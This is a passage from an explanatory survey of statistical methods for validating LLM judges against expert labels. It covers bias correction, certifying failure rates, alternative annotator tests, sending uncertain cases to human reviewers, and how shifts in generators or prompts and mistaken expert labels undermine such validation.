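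Other methods get somewhat more accurate estimates from the same expert labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels to set a plausible range for the verifier's error rates, then rules out estimates that would require rates outside it. This method gives up strict unbiasedness, but it lowered the squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when it also grouped outputs by the verifier's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

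*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses which outputs the experts label, because checking a judge's reliability takes the very expert labels that the judge was supposed to reduce the need for. The method draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole collection. This needed 32.5% fewer labels than random choice and saved $1,041.67 in one medical example. It works only if the judge's agreement with experts on that subset also tends to be close to its agreement with them overall, which is least certain where models share errors that experts don't make.

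### Biases that machine verdicts cannot reveal

Machine verdicts are inexpensive, so it is tempting to collect more of them and estimate the bias from those alone. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that for a common kind of bias this is impossible. Suppose a verifier compares answers in pairs and tends to prefer elaborate ones. In the standard model, the log-odds that it prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

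$$(q_a - q_b) + k\,(x_a - x_b)$$

where $q$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and $k$ is the bias. Now add 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract 1 from $k$. Every predicted comparison stays the same, so no number of comparisons can show whether the elaborate answers are better or the verifier just likes them. On 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $k$. Software can still report a "debiased" score, but the score depends on an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average. Where that was false, the correction removed real quality and made the ranking worse.

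A researcher can test whether a verifier prefers whichever answer comes first without expert labels, by swapping the order and seeing whether the verdict changes. Xu and colleagues test for a bias about elaboration in a similar way, showing the verifier terse and elaborate versions of the same content so that quality stays fixed. The alternative is to collect trusted labels, and as few as ten were enough to decide whether a correction was safe to use. The correction helped five cheaper models a lot but didn't help frontier models. Rewriting answers can expose a bias about presentation, but a verifier that is wrong about the medical facts will probably misjudge both versions, so someone who knows the right answer has to label them.

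### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect verifier

Sometimes a company only needs to know that a generator fails less often than some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this that allows for the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the verifier accepts 95% of right outputs and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a generator is exactly at the limit, the verifier will rightly reject 7% of its outputs and wrongly reject 4.5%, or 11.5% in total. The company certifies the generator only if the verifier's rejection rate is far enough below 11.5% to allow for uncertainty in the verifier's error rates, which the company estimates from a small set of expert labels. The test keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a generator at or over the limit below a chosen level, such as 5%.

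Whether the verifier helps at all depends on how good it is. With 200 expert labels and 10,000 machine verdicts, the formula gives these approximate results:

| Method | True failure rate with an even chance of certification |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 6% |
| Verifier that accepts 95% of right outputs and rejects 70% of wrong ones | 5% |
| The same verifier, if its error rates were known exactly | 9% |
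| Verifier that accepts 99% of right outputs and rejects 90% of wrong ones | 8% |

A higher figure is better because the company can then certify more of the generators that really are below 10%. With the weaker verifier, the test is less useful than the 200 expert labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the verifier's error rates. Feng and colleagues found that tests based on prediction-powered inference often detected more good generators than their own test did, but theirs shows what kind of mistakes the verifier makes.

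### The alternative annotator test

Averages and failure rates concern replacement in the weakest sense. To decide whether a model can take a person's place in labelling individual items, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare it with the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and then:

1. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others.
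2. The model's score is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person. The person's score is the share on which they do at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. The model beats the person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus an allowance. The allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts' time costs more.
4. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

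The allowance lets a model pass without being as good as an expert. If an expert scores 85% and the model 70%, the model can still win the comparison if there are enough items. A hospital might reasonably set a smaller allowance.

On nine of ten datasets, one or more of the six models passed with at least one style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of GPT-4's often-quoted 85% agreement with people. Even within the single task of rating images of skin lesions, the models did well on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

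A recent successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether the group still agrees as well. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35.3% of the 201 combinations tested passed, rising to 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where chance-corrected agreement between people is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for the model to match.

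A model does better on both tests when it agrees with the group. Careless annotators can make the older test easier to pass, because the model only has to outperform them. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed with each other.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A verifier can replace the expert on only those cases where it is confident enough. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes how to set the confidence threshold to meet a target the user chooses, such as 90% agreement with people on the cases that the verifier judges. The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step, checking the verdicts against about 500 human labels. It stops before the statistical upper limit on disagreement exceeds 10%. If 300 of the labelled cases are above the threshold, for instance, the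 verifier may disagree with people on at most 22 of them, or 7.3%. The margin below 10% allows for chance, which guarantees that the chosen threshold meets the target at least 90% of the time.

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't work well, because models overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and use how much its answers agree as the measure of confidence. A small model judges first and passes uncertain cases to larger ones. If the largest model's confidence is also too low, it gives no verdict, and a company that needs one has to ask a person.

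For a target of 90% on summaries of online posts, the models judged 55.7% of cases, so people would have to judge the rest. For a target of 85% on chatbot answers, the models judged 63.2%. Human annotators also found the declined cases harder, agreeing with the majority 81.5% of the time on those, compared with 90.2% on the cases the models judged. This division of work is sensible, but it leaves experts with the cases on which a single expert's verdict is least dependable.

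The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for checking output. Jung and colleagues tested it on choices between two answers. If the task is instead to accept or reject outputs, and 95% of them are right, a verifier that accepts everything meets a 90% target without catching any errors. A company would do better to limit the share of *accepted* outputs that are wrong, and to set that limit well below the generator's own error rate. The limit would still be an average, so a verifier could meet it overall while being wrong about every patient with a rare disease.

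Dorner and colleagues also point out that if the verifier declines more of one generator's weak answers than another's, comparing the two generators on the remaining cases gives a distorted result.

### Changes that undo a validation

All of these methods assume that the labelled cases resemble the ones the verifier will judge later. A new generator can break this assumption without any visible sign. In the sample of 200, the verifier accepted 96% of right outputs and rejected 55% of wrong ones. Suppose the company switches to a generator that is also right 80% of the time but makes subtler errors, so the verifier rejects only 17% of them, the rate Zhou and colleagues found for one verifier and a strong generator. The verifier now passes about 94% of outputs, and subtracting the old 6-point bias gives an estimate of 88%. The company would think the new generator was better, although both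 are right 80% of the time.

Jung and colleagues tested a milder change. They set the threshold using answers from some chatbots and applied it to answers from others, and the guarantee still held more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but all the chatbots came from one collection, so the result is weaker evidence that the guarantee would hold for a generator much stronger than any in the labelled set.

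A judge's prompt can matter just as much. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only how many of the examples in the prompt showed an accepted answer. Too many acceptances inflated the measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points, while too many rejections had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge was still unreliable on individual answers.

The safest policy is to keep labelling a small random sample of current outputs, and to label more whenever the generator, the prompt or the kind of case changes. But small samples won't reveal small changes. With 200 labels, the company in the example can estimate the verifier's 6-point bias only to within about 4.7 points either way.

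### When the expert labels are wrong

The formulas above all rely on the experts' verdicts being correct. Suppose the experts all learned an outdated rule and wrongly pass 5% of all outputs. The corrected figure of 82% is then a good estimate of the share these experts would pass, but the share that should pass is about 77%. More labels from the same experts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

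A verifier that followed the new rule would also score worse on tests of replacement. If it made the same mistake as the experts, the escalation method would treat their agreement as evidence that the verifier can safely judge such cases alone.

If experts make different mistakes, having several of them label each output and discuss their disagreements will remove many of those mistakes. This can be a lot of work when experts disagree often, as the physicians did on a quarter of rubric criteria. It also doesn't remove mistakes that all the experts share, and a panel of models has the same limitation.

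To find shared mistakes, someone has to check some labels against evidence other than expert opinion, for instance by reproducing a reported security flaw or following up patients after discharge. This takes longer than labelling, but a few dozen checks could reveal an error that thousands more labels would only repeat. No such check exists for judgements like whether a paper is important enough to publish.
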